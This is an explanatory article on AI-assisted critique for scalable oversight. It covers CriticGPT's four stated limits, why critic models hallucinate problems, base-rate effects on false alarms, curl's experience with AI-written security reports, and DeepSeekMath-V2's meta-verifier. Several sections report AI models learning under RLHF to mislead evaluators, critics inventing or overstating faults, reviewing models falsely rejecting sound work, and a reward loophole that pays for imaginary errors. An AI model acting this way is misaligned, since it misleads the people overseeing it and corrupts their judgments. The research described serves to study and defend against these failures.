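# The limits of AI-assisted critique: invented problems, dispersed errors and tasks experts still misjudge

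## How AI-assisted critique works and what its makers said it could not do

In AI-assisted critique, one language model, called the critic, helps a person check another model's answer. The critic is given the question and the answer and writes a critique describing the problems it finds, which the person reads before judging the answer. Researchers consider this a form of scalable oversight, which means helping people judge the work of models that are more knowledgeable or capable than they are. The best-known critic is CriticGPT, which OpenAI presented in June 2024. OpenAI's announcement, *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), named four limits: critics invent problems, CriticGPT was trained only on short answers, some errors are spread across an answer, and some tasks may be too hard for even an expert with a model's help to evaluate.

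### Why trainers need help

Chat models learn much of their behaviour from people's ratings. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the procedure, known as RLHF, into three steps. First, people rate or compare the model's answers; OpenAI pays these people and calls them trainers. The developers then train a reward model to predict how people would rate an answer. Finally, they adjust the chat model so that the reward model gives its answers high scores. The truth of an answer affects this process only through people's opinions of it, so the process doesn't penalise errors that trainers overlook, and it rewards errors that make an answer look better.

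Trainers overlook errors because they get tired, run short of time, or rush when they are paid per example. Casper and colleagues think better management could fix most of this. But they consider it a fundamental problem that people give poor feedback on hard tasks even when they have all the information and plenty of time. When OpenAI introduced CriticGPT, it raised a related concern that as ChatGPT becomes more accurate, its remaining mistakes become subtler and the comparisons RLHF relies on become harder to make.

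Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that ordinary training made wrong answers harder for people to catch. They trained two small models with RLHF, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs, and paid people to judge whether outputs from before and after the training were correct. The evaluators had three minutes for a question and ten for a program. After RLHF they approved more of the outputs, although the models had barely become more correct. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one version of the reading task, and by 18.3 percentage points in programming. The time limits were tight, and the programming task used a stand-in for human ratings as its reward (a program had to pass the two simplest tests), so the size of these increases may not carry over to a professional trainer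 with an hour to spare, but their direction is worrying.

### One answer and its critique

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), the research paper on CriticGPT, gives a short example. ChatGPT was asked to write a Python function that takes a file path and opens the file, but refuses any file outside the directory "/safedir". Its plausible-looking solution converts the path to its absolute form and uses "startswith" to check whether the result begins with "/safedir". CriticGPT quoted that line and commented that the check is insecure, because a user could get round it with symlinks (file system entries that point somewhere else) or with a directory of a similar name.

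A file in "/safedir_old" has a path that begins with "/safedir", so the function opens it. GitHub's *Partial path traversal vulnerability*, a documentation page for its code scanner, describes the same flaw in Java and a simple fix, which is to add a slash to the end of the directory's name before comparing.

People miss this error too. The security guidelines of OpenStack, an open-source cloud-computing project, once included sample code that used the same prefix test and was meant to keep users inside a directory. In *Docs*, a bug report to the project, Kaiser showed that the code would treat the private key of a user "admin" as inside the folder "/home/ad". Another developer ran the sample, got a result that made the code look safe, and suspected a paste error. Kaiser replied that the result depends on which folder the code is run from.

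CriticGPT's advice was worse than its diagnosis. It recommended a different command, "commonpath", which compares paths folder by folder and so handles the similar names, but it applied that command to a path whose symlinks had not been resolved. The corrected code in OpenStack's *Restrict path access to prevent path traversal* resolves symlinks before comparing paths. A trainer who followed the critique exactly would have closed only one of the two holes it named, though the critique also mentioned, vaguely, that a more robust method would work.

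The critique also objected that the function opens files only for reading and that printing error messages can expose sensitive details. McAleese and colleagues concede that the critic overstates the severity of these other issues. So even in a showcase example, the trainer gets several claims, each attached to a quoted piece of the answer, and has to separate the security hole from the overstated objections.

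### How OpenAI trained the critic

The basic set-up came from an earlier OpenAI project. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models to imitate human-written critiques of summaries. With the models' critiques, people found about 50% more flaws. They found flaws that a writer had planted 45% of the time, compared with 27% without help. CriticGPT, a model of the GPT-4 family, was trained with RLHF rather than imitation, and it critiqued code that ChatGPT had written for real requests.

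To begin training the critic, a trainer adds a subtle bug to code written by ChatGPT and describes the bug as if reporting it in a code review. The trainer also tests the altered code on an existing critic, and is supposed to keep the bug only if that critic misses it in at least one of three attempts. McAleese and colleagues did not enforce this rule strictly, but they found that it made the bugs noticeably harder for both themselves and the critics to find.

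The same trainer then ranks four critiques of the altered code, three written by models and one that is the trainer's own description. A reward model learns to predict these rankings, and reinforcement learning trains the critic to write critiques that the reward model scores highly. A final search over candidate critiques trades off missed bugs against invented ones. This procedure is RLHF applied to critiques instead of answers, and it has the same weakness of rewarding false claims that trainers believe.

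Planting bugs gives trainers a known error, called a reference bug, to check each critique against. For part of the data, OpenAI instead asked trainers to rank critiques of unaltered code. This is harder, because a trainer who does not know what is wrong with the code has to check every claim in every critique, some of them obscure, and can hardly tell what all the critiques have missed. Style then sways the ranking. Many unaltered answers also contain no serious bug, so they teach the critic little.

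When two trainers compared the same two critiques of ordinary low-rated ChatGPT answers, they often disagreed about which was better. They agreed significantly more when they were shown an inserted bug and its description. They also agreed far more on whether a critique had caught the reference bug than on whether it contained an invented one. This second difference should concern anyone who relies on critiques, because whether a bug exists seems like a matter of fact and the trainers had programming experience. McAleese and colleagues also trained critics without any inserted bugs, and these critics did much worse. The researchers suspect that noisier rankings were the cause, although GPT-4 replaced the human raters in that comparison.

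The bugs people insert differ from the mistakes ChatGPT makes, and the critic learned to overlook several kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. For this reason the researchers also tested it on naturally occurring bugs, which they took from code that an earlier trainer had marked down with a clear explanation. Those bugs are easier to find, because somebody had already noticed them. Neither set contains the natural errors that nobody noticed, which are the ones a critic is most useful for finding.

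### What the trainers measured

Trainers did not know who or what had written a critique when they scored it. They used seven-point scales, and the scores come down to four measures:

- whether the critique caught the reference bug;
- comprehensiveness, meaning that it left out no clear and severe problem;
- whether it contained at least one hallucinated problem, which is a problem the answer does not have, or at least one nitpick, a complaint that is true but trivial;
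- how helpful it was overall, compared with the other critiques.

Precision is the share of reported problems that are real, and recall is the share of real problems that are reported. If an answer has two bugs and a critic lists four problems, one of them real, the critic's precision is 25% and its recall is 50%. The reference-bug and comprehensiveness scores behave like recall. The score for invented problems and nitpicks is a rougher guide to precision because it counts critiques, not claims, so a critique with one false claim among ten does as badly as one whose claims are all false. Precision and recall also trade off against each other. McAleese and colleagues consistently found that critiques with more claims caught more bugs but also contained more invented problems and nitpicks.

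On naturally occurring bugs, trainers preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human's in 62.8% of comparisons. They preferred critiques by humans with CriticGPT's help to those by humans alone in 60.4%. The paper's margins of error are a little over two points either way at the 69% confidence level. At the more usual 95% level, they would be about twice as wide, and both ranges would still be entirely above 50%.

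The human reviewers were competent but not elite. They came from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, reported a median of five years' experience with Python, and spent around fifty minutes on each critique. They could run the code and consult manuals. McAleese and colleagues attribute the reviewers' weaker performance relative to the model mainly to shorter reviews, then to gaps in specialist knowledge, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. They think one could surely find people who would beat the model. Reviewers who had CriticGPT's help started from its text and edited it, commonly deleting some of its comments and seldom adding their own.

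The team's 60.4% is no better than the 62.8% for the model alone. But adding a person led to fewer invented problems and less nitpicking than CriticGPT produced by itself, and the teams still wrote far more comprehensive critiques than people without help.

All of these are preferences between critiques, not correct verdicts on answers. OpenAI blurs this distinction a little when it says in its announcement that people with CriticGPT's help "outperform those without help 60% of the time". A second trainer judged only which critique was better. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that they assume better critiques lead to better training data. A proper test would train one chat model on labels that trainers gave with a critic's help and another on labels they gave without it, then compare the code the two models write, but this was too expensive. On hard competition problems, where the researchers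 could score verdicts directly, the critic gave no significant help.

The researchers also looked for errors that nobody had noticed by running the critic over a large part of ChatGPT's training data that a trainer had rated "flawless", most of it not code. When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of these cases found that the critique had exposed something that substantially lowered the rating. When a second trainer re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. Part of this gap may come from selection, since the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged. The 24% also depends on the reviewer's opinion of the critique, because there was no reference bug to check it against.

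### The four limits of June 2024

A critique improves a label only if the critic makes a true claim, the trainer judges that claim correctly, the error is one a comment can point to, and the task is one the trainer and critic can handle together. The limits OpenAI described affect different parts of this process.

Critics sometimes report problems that don't exist. CriticGPT invented fewer than ChatGPT did, but McAleese and colleagues call the absolute rate of nitpicks and invented bugs "still quite high". These false reports can also lead to wrong labels, since OpenAI says trainers sometimes make mistakes after seeing them. Inventing a bug is worse than missing one, because it can persuade trainers to change a correct verdict, while a missed bug leaves them where they would have been without help. If critics repeatedly invent the same sort of problem, the labels will all be biased in the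 same direction, and a reward model will learn that bias.

Dispersed errors do not fit CriticGPT's format, which attaches each comment to a quoted passage. That format works well for the "startswith" line. But a program might have one function that checks the path correctly and another, much further down, that builds a new path from the user's input and opens it. Each function looks fine when read alone, and there is no single line to quote. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI studied errors that can be pointed out in one place and did not investigate dispersed ones.

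The altered answers in the training data were also short. They averaged about 400 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and 95% had 660 or fewer. None of the test code spanned multiple files. The researchers wrote that the setting resembled the ChatGPT of 2024 and did not represent future agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves.

The remaining limit is task difficulty. OpenAI wrote that if a task or an answer is complex enough, even an expert with a model's help may not be able to evaluate it correctly. More training data or a longer context would not obviously fix this, because a person still makes the final judgment. A critic may make a true and important claim that looks much like a false one to a reader who cannot confirm it.

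The preference rates of 2024 are a poor guide to what a present-day critic can do. OpenAI said that year that it was beginning to build critics like CriticGPT into its labelling work. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, an OpenAI post whose first author had also worked on CriticGPT, wrote that the older critic was made for simpler tasks and "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". Its successor can search a whole code repository and run the code, and by October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside the company. The limits have changed less. Trębacz and colleagues still gave up some recall to reduce false alarms, and still warned that teams might take a clean review for a guarantee of safety. Later evidence on longer answers, harder tasks and evaluators shown a wrong critique bears on how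 far each limit holds for newer critics.

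## Why critics report problems that are not there, and how often

A hallucinated problem can look just like a real one. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on a short, human-written Python program that encrypts and decrypts text with a secret key. CriticGPT reported that the program imports its encryption library as "Crypto" instead of the preferred "Cryptodome", which risks a clash with an older, insecure library. It also reported that the program discards the authentication tag, a short code that shows whether someone has tampered with the message. The researchers note that at least one of these comments is a hallucinated bug, but they don't say which. The complaint about the tag looks right, because the program never checks the tag when it decrypts. The complaint about the name is more likely to be invented, since the library's standard package installs as "Crypto" on purpose, to replace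 the older library. A trainer would need to know a fair amount about Python packaging to see that.

At least five things can push a critic towards claims like this, and the evidence for them is uneven.

### Requests, rewards and raters

Asking a model to list the problems in an answer implies that there are some. If the answer is sound, a model trained to follow instructions can comply only by exaggerating a quibble or making something up. CriticGPT's set-up built in this assumption. During reinforcement learning, the critic saw only prompts that asked for a critique, and most of the answers it trained on had a bug that a trainer had inserted. The final search over candidate critiques began each candidate with the mark that opens a quotation from the answer, which forced the model to pick a passage to comment on, and it added the mark again after each round of comments. Without the search,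 CriticGPT could also report no problem. The prompt is therefore a plausible cause of false claims, but McAleese and colleagues report no comparison with a neutral request, so the share it caused is unknown.

Models can also reject correct work without being asked a leading question. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025) asked GPT-4 whether proposed solutions to puzzles were correct, and used software that checks such puzzles exactly to identify false rejections. GPT-4 rejected 15% of the correct plans for stacking blocks. When the researchers disguised the same kind of puzzle by giving the objects and actions unrelated names, it rejected 97% (100 of 103). The logic had not changed, so the model seems to have answered "wrong" when it could not follow a plan.

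GPT-4's overall accuracy on the disguised puzzle was about 80%, but 79% of the plans were wrong, so a checker that rejected everything would have done about as well. In another task, colouring the points of a network so that no two linked points have the same colour, GPT-4 rejected 96% of the correct solutions, and its critiques cited links that did not exist. These rates come from the 2023 version of GPT-4 that Stechly and colleagues tested, but an experiment described below found that some models from 2026 also reject when in doubt.

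Rewards may also lead critics to invent problems. If a critic is scored on whether it names a known bug, every extra claim is another chance to name it, and a false claim lowers the score only if the rater notices. McAleese and colleagues found that models that invented bugs more often also caught more real ones, as this explanation predicts. But that is a correlation across models, and CriticGPT's own training does not fit such a simple explanation. Its trainers were told to prefer accurate, concise critiques. Reinforcement learning on their rankings made the critic more cautious, so it missed more bugs but more of its claims were true. The researchers then added the search, which gives a candidate critique a bonus for each passage it quotes. The explicit reward for making more claims therefore came from the search, and the learned reward worked against it. How far a reward encourages invention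 seems to depend on how heavily it penalizes false claims.

People respond to a similar incentive. At the end of January 2026, the curl project, which maintains a widely used open-source program for transferring data, stopped paying for reports of security flaws. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project blamed "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith". The parallel is limited, because a dishonest reporter knows that the claim is false, whereas training can favour false claims without the model intending anything.

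Penalising false claims also requires raters who can recognise them. Trainers scored each critique for fake problems on a scale whose midpoint meant "I'm unsure", and their agreement was comparatively weak. If trainers give obscure claims the benefit of the doubt, the reward model will learn not to penalise them, and the critic will make more of them. McAleese and colleagues measured the disagreement, but the rest of this argument is inference, because they did not sort false claims by how hard they were to check. In the closest evidence, which concerns answers rather than critiques, Wen and colleagues found that RLHF made wrong answers more convincing to people who had little time to check them.

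### Missing context

A critic that sees only a question and an answer has to guess at everything else. Whether a line of code is a bug may depend on the version of a library, on whether code in another file has already checked the input, or on how the documentation says the program should behave. CriticGPT could not open other files. Later critics can, but even a whole codebase may not contain the information needed to tell whether something is a bug.

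In May 2026 the curl project received a security analysis of its code by Mythos, an Anthropic model. The analysis listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, and according to its notes, the system had re-checked each one against the source code. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, curl's lead developer, Stenberg (2026), wrote that three were false positives because they described shortcomings already mentioned in curl's documentation. Re-reading the code would not have corrected that mistake. The scan covered curl's two source code directories, and Stenberg does not discuss whether the model had also read the documentation.

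*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives firmer evidence from an experiment in which five language models acted as quality-control reviewers on 19 tasks. In each task, a user wants a restaurant that meets several criteria, such as a cheap French one in Nashville with good food and good service. An assistant recommends a restaurant, and the reviewing model accepts or rejects the recommendation after reading excerpts from customer reviews. The researchers built the tasks so that the recommendation either met every criterion or broke exactly one, and the excerpts always included the one that exposed any fault. They could therefore identify false rejections without relying on a rater's opinion of the critique.

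Each excerpt had a label naming the restaurant it was about in half of the trials, and the same text appeared without the label in the other half. Adding the label cut the odds that a model would reject a sound recommendation by about two-thirds. Two language models, one of which was also among the five reviewers, sorted the reasons given for all 934 false rejections, and two people checked a sample. About 60% of the false rejections without labels cited the difficulty of telling which restaurant an excerpt described, while none of those with labels did. A model's stated reason may not be what caused its verdict, but the fall in false rejections does not depend on the stated reasons. Of the five causes, missing context has the best support because this experiment changed only the context.

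### When a record of careful work invites suspicion

Chen and colleagues also varied how the assistant presented its recommendation. AI systems that carry out tasks often provide a procedural trace, an account of the steps they claim to have taken. The reviewing model saw no trace, a four-step summary, a walkthrough of every criterion, or the same walkthrough with an added assurance that the assistant had re-examined one specific criterion. When the recommendation was faulty, that was the criterion it violated, so the assurance was false. Three runs of each combination produced 4,551 usable judgments.

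The models rejected at least 99% of the faulty recommendations however detailed the reassuring trace was, and they nearly always named the right fault. But the longer traces made some models reject more of the sound recommendations. The table gives the share of sound recommendations that each model rejected with no trace and with the fullest one.

| Reviewing model | Excerpts without labels | Excerpts with labels |
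|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% → 96% | 25% → 65% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53% → 75% | 26% → 54% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 37% → 58% | 5% → 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | 22% → 30% and 26% → 37% | little change |

Chen and colleagues interpret this with signal detection theory, which separates two reasons why a judge might reject more often. Sensitivity is how well the judge tells faulty work from sound work. The criterion is how much evidence of a fault the judge requires before rejecting, so a judge with a lower criterion rejects more readily when unsure. If H is the share of faulty work that the judge rejects and F is the share of sound work that it rejects, sensitivity is z(H) − z(F) and the criterion is −(z(H) + z(F))/2, where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Chen and colleagues conclude that the traces lowered the criterion and left sensitivity about the same.

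The increase in false rejections is much better established than the claim that the models' ability to discriminate stayed the same, which depends on very few cases. For all five models together, without labels, the false-rejection rate F rose from 39% to 60% between no trace and the walkthrough, which on its own would reduce sensitivity. Sensitivity did not fall because the hit rate H also rose, from 98.6% to 100%. But that is a difference of about four judgments out of 285, and because z changes steeply near 100%, those few judgments have a large effect on sensitivity.

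Chen and colleagues suggest that a fuller account of checking makes a reviewer more suspicious because it contains more assertions to confirm, and because some models treat "not proven" as "wrong". In about half of the false rejections that remained with labels, the model rejected the restaurant because no review positively confirmed one of the criteria. Length alone is a poor explanation, since Qwen's model rejected slightly more sound work after the plain walkthrough (98%) than after the longer version (96%). That model's confidence gave no useful warning of its errors, averaging 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one.

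This is good evidence that presentation can cause false alarms in some models, but it tells us little about how common the effect is. The study covers only 19 restaurant tasks, and its reviewers gave a single verdict with a reason, not a critique with many claims. The two steady models both come from Anthropic, so we can't tell from the results whether size, training or something else kept them steady. Chen and colleagues also told every model in its instructions that the assistant was sometimes wrong. This may help explain why two of the models rejected a quarter of the sound recommendations even with labels and no trace, but the study did not vary that instruction.

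### Why the same critic's alarms become less trustworthy

Even a critic whose claims are mostly true will often produce a critique with something false in it. If each claim is false with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that a critique with n claims contains at least one false claim is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. When q is 0.1, that chance is about 34% for four claims and 65% for ten. Real claims are not independent, because a critic that misunderstands a program's purpose may make several false claims about it. The false claims would then be concentrated in fewer critiques.

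Four claims is a realistic number, since CriticGPT's critiques quoted four passages on average. McAleese and colleagues found that these critiques contained invented problems and nitpicks much more often than critiques written by people. The arithmetic may explain part of that gap, because people working without a model's help also made fewer comments. A reviewer who makes two comments is less likely to make a bad one than a critic that makes four, even if both are equally reliable on each comment. The measure counts critiques with at least one bad claim, so it can't show how much of the gap comes from the number of comments and how much from their reliability.

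A different calculation applies when a critic raises an alarm about an answer and someone wants to know whether the answer is really flawed. That depends on the critic, and also on how many of the answers are flawed to begin with:

share of alarms that are right = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

When fewer answers are flawed, a smaller share of a critic's flags are correct, even if the critic catches flawed answers and wrongly flags sound ones at the same rates. Consider a hypothetical critic that flags 80% of flawed answers and 20% of sound ones, and that reviews 1,000 answers. If half the answers are flawed, it flags 400 flawed answers and 100 sound ones, so 80% of its flags are correct. If a tenth are flawed, it flags 80 flawed answers and 180 sound ones, so about 31% of its flags are correct. If one in a hundred is flawed, about 4% are correct.

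The critic is equally good in all three cases, and only the quality of the answers differs. As a chat model improves, a larger share of an unchanged critic's alarms are therefore false. If a tenth of the answers are flawed, this critic would have to cut its false alarms on sound answers from 20% to about 2% for 80% of its alarms to be right. It might have to cut them further, because the flaws that remain in a better model's answers are likely to be subtler, and the critic would catch fewer of them.

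Some of the models that Chen and colleagues tested would do much worse. With unlabelled excerpts and the fullest trace, Qwen's model rejected almost all of the faulty recommendations and 96% of the sound ones. If a tenth of the recommendations were faulty, only about 10% of its rejections would be right, so a reader would learn almost nothing from a rejection.

Both of the main test sets for CriticGPT consisted of code with known bugs. Such sets can show that a critic adds false claims to true ones, but not how often it reports problems in an answer that has none.

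### What the audit of "flawless" answers can tell

OpenAI's audit of "flawless" training data came closest to testing critique on good answers. Reviewers confirmed a substantial problem in 24% of the answers that the critic had flagged, compared with 6% marked down on a second rating without critiques.

The audited critic was right only a quarter of the time, but this may be mostly because few of the answers were flawed. If about 6% were flawed, the hypothetical critic above, which catches 80% of flawed answers and wrongly flags 20% of sound ones, would be right in only 20% of its alarms, slightly less often than the audited critic. The comparison is loose, because 6% is only the share of answers in which trainers noticed flaws without help, and the exercise was meant to find errors that trainers miss.

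The other 76% of alarms were not all hallucinated. Reviewers were deciding whether the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. A true claim could fail that test if it described a trivial fault, a fault the reviewer considered harmless for this user, or a serious error the reviewer could not confirm. McAleese and colleagues do not break down the 76%, so if the reviewers judged correctly, it is an upper limit on the share of alarms that described no real problem.

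Most of the answers in the audit were not code, which put the critic outside what it had trained on and probably made it less accurate. But the researchers used the cautious version of CriticGPT, without the search that pushes it to comment, which probably had the opposite effect. A critic built today could do better or worse than 24% on today's answers, and the base-rate formula suggests that even a much better critic could get a similar figure if the answers have also improved.

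### False reports at curl

Open-source maintainers now check many model-written claims, and curl is a well-documented case. Daniel Stenberg publishes the project's figures. Members of curl's security team, who know the code well and face the consequences of their decisions, judge whether each report is valid.

In his spring 2025 post *Updated bug bounty stats, six years in*, Stenberg counted 520 reports since the project had begun paying for them. The team had confirmed 78 (15%) as vulnerabilities and marked only 11 as "AI slop", meaning worthless model-written text. By early July, only about 5% of the reports submitted in 2025 had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities, according to CoClaw, a website that summarises Stenberg's posts. Three or four people each spent between half an hour and three hours on every report, so a single false one could take up between an hour and a half and twelve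 hours of work.

In its coverage of a talk by Stenberg, LWN, a news site about Linux and open-source software, described how the project tried to discourage such reports. He asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough. Finally, the project stopped paying for reports. Two weeks later Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*, wrote that fewer reports were coming in but that some were still slop.

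Stenberg (2026) reported in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April slop was no longer a problem, and the share of reports that the team confirmed as vulnerabilities had recovered to 15–16%, slightly above its 2024 level. Reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025, and almost all showed signs of AI use. In an informal poll, maintainers of other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told him they were seeing the same trend.

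When someone asked on social media why the quality of reports had suddenly improved, Stenberg, posting as bagder, answered, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Better tooling is probably the main reason, since the other projects had not all stopped paying for reports in the same month. But curl had just stopped paying, which must have driven away some of the people who sent in anything a chatbot produced. We can't tell from the curl figures alone how much of the improvement came from better models and how much from better-motivated reporters.

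In November 2026, Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, a service that searches important open-source projects for security flaws, reported 45 vulnerabilities to curl. Stenberg gives the curl team's initial verdicts in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. The table compares them with the results for the Mythos analysis from May and the earlier reports, most of which people had presumably written themselves.

| Claimed vulnerabilities | Number | Confirmed as vulnerabilities | Other real bugs | Neither |
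|---|---|---|---|---|
| All paid-programme reports, 2019 to spring 2025 | 520 | 78 | 104 | 338 |
| Mythos, May 2026 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| OSS-Scanner, November 2026 | 45 | 5 | 36 | 4 |

How often OSS-Scanner was wrong depends on what counts as an error. Of the 45 vulnerabilities it claimed to find, 40 (89%) were not vulnerabilities, but only 4 (9%) involved no real fault in the code. Among the earlier reports, 65% described neither a vulnerability nor a bug. The scanner therefore rarely invented a fault, but it routinely exaggerated how serious the fault was. Stenberg says the reports are high in quality but use the word "vulnerability" far too readily, and he adds that human reporters have trouble with the same distinction. In 2024, CriticGPT also overstated the severity of minor issues.

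Swamped with reports, the curl team had also decided to stop treating the most improbable problems as low-severity vulnerabilities, so some of the 36 bugs might have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier. Models now search for strange combinations of options that real programs are unlikely to use. When such a combination fails, a report of the failure is correct, but deciding whether it is a security problem requires judging how people use the software.

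Only one of the 45 findings was a complete hallucination. It had the issue exactly backwards, and the recommended change would have introduced the vulnerability that the finding described. A maintainer who trusted the scanner because of the other 44 findings could have made curl less secure by applying that change.

The Mythos figures are harder to interpret. Three of five reported vulnerabilities were false positives, a high proportion but a tiny sample. According to Stenberg, the same analysis also listed about twenty ordinary bugs with hardly any false positives. He points out that earlier AI tools had already led to between two and three hundred fixes, which left fewer and harder bugs to find. This resembles the base-rate problem, since once most of the real flaws are gone, a larger share of the vulnerabilities a tool reports are likely not to be vulnerabilities.

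### How the judge changes the rate

Anthropic reports a far more favorable figure for its models' security findings across many projects. Anthropic (2026) lists 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities that its models had found by 2 November 2026. Outside security firms engaged by Anthropic reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94.2% of those to be real.

Much of the large gap between this rate and the 11% of OSS-Scanner's claims that curl confirmed comes from who judged the findings and by what rule. The firms reproduce each problem and decide whether it is genuine. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), a finding counts as a true positive even if it duplicates a known issue or the maintainers won't fix it, for instance because it involves a threat their project doesn't try to defend against. curl's maintainers asked whether a problem could realistically harm users. Under a rule closer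 to the firms', which also counts ordinary bugs, 41 of OSS-Scanner's 45 findings (91%) were real, which is close to the firms' rate.

The 94.2% also covers only the candidates that somebody reviewed, a sixth of the total. Anthropic prioritizes findings of critical and high severity, so the reviewed sample may not resemble the rest. It sent another 3,225 findings to maintainers without this review and warns that some may be false. Anthropic considers the number of fixes a more reliable measure of impact than the true-positive rate, though a slow one. By early November, maintainers had fixed 629 of the 5,087 vulnerabilities reported to them.

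## Filtering out invented problems and what the filter costs

Invented problems do less harm if something removes them before a person reads the critique. Developers have tried three main ways to do this: generating many critiques and keeping the best-scoring one, asking another model whether the reported problems exist, and requiring evidence that a computer can run. All three also remove some real problems, though which ones depends on the method.

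### Choosing among candidate critiques

OpenAI's name for the final search it added to CriticGPT is Force Sampling Beam Search. McAleese and colleagues describe how it builds and ranks critiques of a single answer:

1. Force the critique to open with a quotation from the answer, and sample four continuations.
2. Score the four critiques with the reward model and keep the best two.
3. Reopen each of the two by deleting its end marker, along with its last paragraph if that paragraph quotes nothing. Force another quotation and sample four continuations of each.
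4. Repeat the scoring and sampling until there have been four rounds in total.
5. Rank the critiques from all the rounds by their reward score plus a length weight times the number of highlights, and output the top one.

The opening round produces four critiques and each of the three later rounds produces eight, so there are 28 candidates to rank. A highlight is a quoted passage with its comment. Suppose critique A has a reward score of 1.0 and two highlights, while critique B has a score of 0.7 and four highlights (the numbers are invented). At a weight of 0.1 per highlight, A wins by 1.2 to 1.1. At 0.2, B wins by 1.5 to 1.4. The ranking changes because a higher weight means the developer will give up more reward score for the two extra highlights.

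McAleese and colleagues tried four weights, which gave critiques with an average of two, three, four and five highlights, and trainers compared the critiques on code with naturally occurring bugs. As the weight rose, the critiques became more comprehensive but did worse at avoiding invented problems and nitpicks. The results form a trade-off curve, and a developer can choose a point on it by changing the weight, without retraining the critic. When the researchers applied the same search and reward model to ordinary ChatGPT, its critiques became more comprehensive but never avoided invented problems and nitpicks as well as CriticGPT's most precise critiques did. Teams of a person and CriticGPT achieved a better combination of the two scores than the search did at any setting. Both scores are based on win rates against other critiques, so the curve doesn't show what share of the claims is false.

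McAleese and colleagues say they don't know which point on the curve is best for RLHF, because they couldn't afford to train a separate chat model for each one. The best point must depend partly on how well trainers reject false claims, which the curve doesn't measure.

The search loses true problems in three ways. It ranks whole critiques, so it discards true claims in the losing critiques and keeps any false ones in the winner. The reward model imitates trainers' rankings, so it probably gives low scores to true claims that trainers find obscure. The search can also choose only among comments that the critic writes, and CriticGPT had learned to leave out kinds of error that were rare in its training data.

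Reviewers can also use the same reward scores to choose which answers to check. In OpenAI's audit of "flawless" training data, putting the answers with the highest-scoring critiques first raised the chance of catching a problem and lowered the rate of invented ones. But a reviewer with limited time may never get to flawed answers whose critiques score badly.

### Asking a second model whether the problems exist

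A reward model gives a critique a single number without reasons. A second model can instead read the critique alongside the answer and check whether each reported problem is there. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe such a check in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. Their system, built at DeepSeek, writes mathematical proofs in ordinary language, and a part of it called the verifier criticises them. They added the check after noticing a flaw in the reward they had planned for the verifier.

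The verifier reads a problem and a proof, describes any faults, and gives the proof a score. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a proof with sound logic but minor errors or omitted details gets 0.5, and a fatally flawed proof gets 0. Mathematicians had scored a set of proofs in the same way, and the verifier's reward depended on how close it came to their scores:

R_format × R_score, where R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

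Here s′ is the verifier's score, s is the mathematicians' score, and R_format checks that the response has the required parts. The reward does not depend on whether the reported faults are real, so a verifier that gives a proof the correct score of 0.5 but justifies it with an imaginary gap earns the full reward. Any training that rewards a critic only for its final verdict has the same loophole.

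To close it, mathematicians also graded the verifier's analyses, and Shao and colleagues trained a meta-verifier to predict those grades. An analysis gets 0 if all the faults it reports are unfounded and 0.5 if some are. It gets 1 if all of them are real, provided that its wording is accurate and its score fits the faults it found. The new reward multiplies this grade by the old terms:

R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta

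The effect is easiest to see on a proof that has one minor error and should score 0.5. The table applies both formulas to four possible analyses of this proof, assuming the meta-verifier makes no mistakes.

| What the verifier reports | Its score for the proof | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real error | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| The real error and an invented one | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Only an invented error | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
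| No error | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When the verifier suspects a proof is wrong but can't find the error, the old reward favoured inventing one, while the new reward favours reporting nothing. But a real error that the meta-verifier fails to recognise also gets zero reward, just as an invented one does, so training also discourages the verifier from reporting real errors that are hard to confirm.

With the new reward, the average quality of the analyses on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier predicted the proofs' scores as accurately as before. However, the quality grades came from the meta-verifier, which had also supplied the reward, so some of the improvement could come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier accepts. New grades from mathematicians would have been more convincing.

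The check is also one-sided by design, because the meta-verifier is instructed to accept an analysis that finds no errors even if the proof has obvious ones. That is reasonable as long as mathematicians have scored the proofs, because R_score then penalises missed errors. But in the last two rounds of training, Shao and colleagues replaced the mathematicians with an automatic procedure. The verifier analyses each proof many times, and the meta-verifier votes several times on every analysis that reports a fault. If enough analyses with the lowest score pass the vote, the proof gets that score. If no reported fault is upheld, it gets a 1. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts.

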